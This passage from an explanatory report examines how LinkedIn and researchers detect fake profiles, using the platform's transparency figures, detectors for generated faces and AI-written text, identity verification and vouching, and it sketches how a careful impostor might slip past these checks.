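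These figures are weak evidence of how well a platform could detect fake profiles at registration, because most of the profile data, such as followers and likes, accumulates after sign-up. On Twitter, the creation date may also have helped separate bots from humans, because the human accounts came from collections made in 2019 or earlier and the bots from one made in 2023. That difference wouldn't help at registration, when every account is new.

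An impostor can also behave normally for a while. In *On Detecting Growing-Up Behaviors of Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied accounts that make friends and comment like ordinary users before they start sending spam or phishing messages. *Integro* (2015) reports that detectors relying on activity or connections are not robust against such imitation. It proposes predicting which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fakes and giving those users' connections less weight as evidence of trust. On the Spanish network Tuenti, this method was up to ten times as precise as an earlier one at detecting fake accounts, though it still needs the account to have connections.

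### What LinkedIn stops, by its own count

LinkedIn blocked or removed about 21.6 million fake accounts in the first half of 2019, and 19.5 million of them never got past registration, according to OODA Loop's *LinkedIn stopped more than 21 million fake accounts this year* (2019). Fraud Blocker's *LinkedIn Removed 200 Million Bots* collects the later figures from LinkedIn's transparency reports. Fraud Blocker sells protection against bots, but its totals for 2023 agree with those in Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)*, a separate compilation by another vendor. The last column of this table follows from the other three:

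| First half of | Stopped at registration | Restricted before any report | Removed after reports | Share stopped at registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19.5 million | 2.0 million | 67,400 | 90% |
| 2021 | 11.6 million | 3.7 million | 85,700 | 75% |
| 2023 | 42.5 million | 15.1 million | 196,000 | 74% |
| 2024 | 70.1 million | 16.2 million | 262,900 | 81% |
| 2025 | 61.2 million | 22.2 million | 385,900 | 73% |

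The number of fake accounts that LinkedIn caught only after registration rose about 11-fold in six years, from 2.1 million to 22.6 million, while the number it stopped at registration only tripled. Impostors may have become better at passing the first checks, or LinkedIn may have become better at finding fake accounts later.

LinkedIn reported a total of almost 90 million fake accounts for the second half of 2025, but it does not appear to have published how many were stopped at registration and how many were restricted later. The total probably includes both, since the two added up to 83.4 million in the previous six months. If so, perhaps around 65 million were stopped at registration.

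Automated systems find most of the fake accounts that LinkedIn removes. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *LinkedIn Job Scams* (2025) quotes a figure of 97.1% from LinkedIn's transparency page. If that figure applies to the first half of 2025, people found the other 2.4 million. Members' reports account for fewer than 0.4 million of those, so LinkedIn's staff must have found about 2 million.

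European reports add little. LinkedIn reported a 46% rise in inauthentic activity for the first half of 2026, but Social Media Today links the rise to automated comments and engagement as well as fake profiles, so it does not measure fake accounts alone. LinkedIn's March 2026 report under the EU's disinformation code gives no count of fake accounts. It refers readers to an indicator on manipulative behaviour, under a measure that LinkedIn has not signed up to.

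The counts exclude fakes that nobody found. In the first half of 2025, LinkedIn acted on 99.5% of the fakes in its count before any member reported them. If another 5 million fakes had gone unnoticed, that figure would be the same, but LinkedIn would have stopped only 94% of all fakes before a report. Automated mass registrations also inflate the counts.

In October 2022 a recruiter told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that the number of LinkedIn profiles claiming almost any role in network security had dropped 7% overnight. KrebsOnSecurity believes LinkedIn had purged fake profiles, which would mean that about one in 14 of those profiles had been fake. LinkedIn declined to discuss the drop.

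In the other case, LinkedIn caught the accounts quickly. In 2025 it sued a company called ProAPIs and a partner firm, alleging that they had created millions of fake accounts to copy members' data. According to the complaint quoted in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026), LinkedIn routinely blocked these accounts within hours, but each could copy hundreds of profiles in that time. LinkedIn would count the blocked accounts as successes even if they had already copied profiles.

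### Profile photos

A platform can also check at sign-up whether a profile photo shows a generated face. In 2023 researchers from LinkedIn and the University of California, Berkeley, reported a detector that caught 99.6% of generated faces while wrongly flagging 1% of real photos. All the generated faces came from three versions of StyleGAN, a program that places facial features such as the eyes in nearly the same position in every image. Those positions vary much more in photos of real people, and a detector can learn the difference from a short list of numbers describing each image.

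Fraud Blocker repeats the 99.6% as if it covered all AI-generated profile pictures. Impostors can now use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step and don't share StyleGAN's fixed layout. Some of the same researchers therefore trained another detector on faces from both kinds of generator. With the false alarm rate set to 0.5%, it caught 98% of faces from generators in its training data but only about 85% from others. Photo detectors, like text detectors, thus do worse on generators they weren't trained on, though the drop was smaller than in many of the text tests. Both experiments date from 2023, so neither measures how many faces from 2026 image generators would get through.

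Many honest members now use apps that turn selfies into AI-generated business portraits, so a photo detector may flag real people, much as a text detector flags AI-polished profiles. An impostor can avoid the photo detector by stealing a little-known person's photo.

### Proof of identity and employment

On September 23, 2026, LinkedIn announced new tools against fake profiles and work histories (Sunil, 2026, *LinkedIn rolls out new tools to combat fake profiles and work histories*). Members can now vouch for current or former colleagues and classmates, and companies can remove people who falsely claim to work for them (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn expands verifications*).

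A LinkedIn member who vouches for someone is confirming that the two worked or studied together, not recommending the person. To vouch, a member must have a verified profile, have been connected with the other person for at least a year, and protect the account with a second login step. Сизов (2026) reports these conditions in *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями*, a Ukrainian summary of an interview with Oscar Rodriguez, a LinkedIn vice-president. Rodriguez also said that LinkedIn had verified 115 million members and more than 700,000 companies.

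That is about 9% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion members. Social Media Today estimates that only about 433 million members are active each month. Even if every verified member were among them, 73% of active members would be unverified. A missing badge is therefore weak evidence that an account is fake, and LinkedIn could not reject everyone without one. The year-long wait also rules out vouching as a check on new members.

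A verification badge is stronger evidence, but it shows only that someone once passed a check. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in June 2025 that companies were paying to rent people's ID-verified LinkedIn profiles. Criminals also share and sell the logins of hijacked accounts, according to Trend Micro's *A Growing Goldmine*. A hijacked account, like the dormant ones TechSpot described, may have years of activity and hundreds of real connections, so it can pass the behavioural checks too.

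Forgery can also defeat identity checks. The North Korean team that GitLab exposed passed just over 40% of its checks. A platform could make a stolen verification badge less useful by asking for a new check whenever someone rewrites an account's work history or logs in from an unfamiliar device. This would not stop an owner who rents out an account and completes the check personally.

Company controls address false claims of employment. They depend on the employer monitoring its staff list, which a large bank is more likely to do than a start-up that has closed. An impostor can also claim to work for a company that doesn't exist, or hijack a real company's page. In April 2026, Indicator published a guide to recognising such pages.

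### What a text screen adds

A text detector is more useful combined with this other evidence than alone. If 1% of sign-ups are fake and one type of internet connection is ten times as common among fakes as among honest people, an account with that connection has odds of 10 to 99 of being fake, a probability of about 9%. Gulati and colleagues' best retrained detector caught 98.66% of fakes and flagged about 2% of genuine profiles, so its flag multiplies the odds by about 49. If the detector also flags this account, the probability that it is fake rises to about 83%, compared with 33% for the text flag alone. The calculation assumes that the connection and the wording are independent clues.

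The danger lies in accounts that the detector passes. If the platform trusts the 98.66% figure, it will calculate that a pass lowers the account's chance of being fake from 9% to about 0.14%, and it will probably ignore the suspicious connection. But if the impostor used a model the detector wasn't trained on, and the detector misses 52% of that model's profiles, the chance is still about 5%. The platform would then have ignored good evidence because the detector missed the profile. A safer system would let a text flag raise suspicion but give a pass little or no weight.

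The other signals could also help the detector learn to recognise new models. When a platform finds a batch of fakes through their shared connections, it gets labelled examples from whatever model the operator is using, even a privately modified one that the platform could never run. This differs from adapting to a batch of unlabelled texts because the platform already knows that the examples are fake. Ayoobi and colleagues needed only about 20 ChatGPT profiles to raise their detector's accuracy to roughly 90%. If a platform had caught 20 of the 135 identities that GitLab found, and one model had written them all, it could have searched for the other 115 by their wording, including any registered from different places. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on profiles.

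Copied text can also link one account to another. Fraud Blocker describes a fake profile of an ExxonMobil security chief whose About section was copied from a real member's profile. A simple search for copied passages would find this without an AI detector, but a language model can reword the passage in seconds.

### One careful impostor

All these methods work best against people who make fake profiles in a hurry. A more careful person might make a single account at home, on an ordinary phone, with an address that nobody else has used, so the platform has no batch to compare it with. The photo might show a real person who has no LinkedIn profile, or come from an image generator that the platform's detector wasn't trained on. A recent model might write the work history, using real members' profiles as examples, and list two small companies that have since closed.

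The impostor then sends a few connection requests a week to people who accept nearly everyone, and posts occasionally. SybilEdge gives these acceptances little weight because those people accept fake and real users alike, but there are no refusals to count against the account. Like most members, the impostor never asks for a verification badge. After a year, a verified accomplice could vouch for the account.

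This method is too slow for spammers, who need thousands of accounts. It may suit a spy who wants to reach a few officials with access to secrets, an approach the Five Eyes agencies warned about. The profile's wording is then one of the few clues left at sign-up, and the impostor can choose a model the detector has never seen. The platform's best chance to catch the impostor may come later, when the account asks someone for confidential information and that person reports it.
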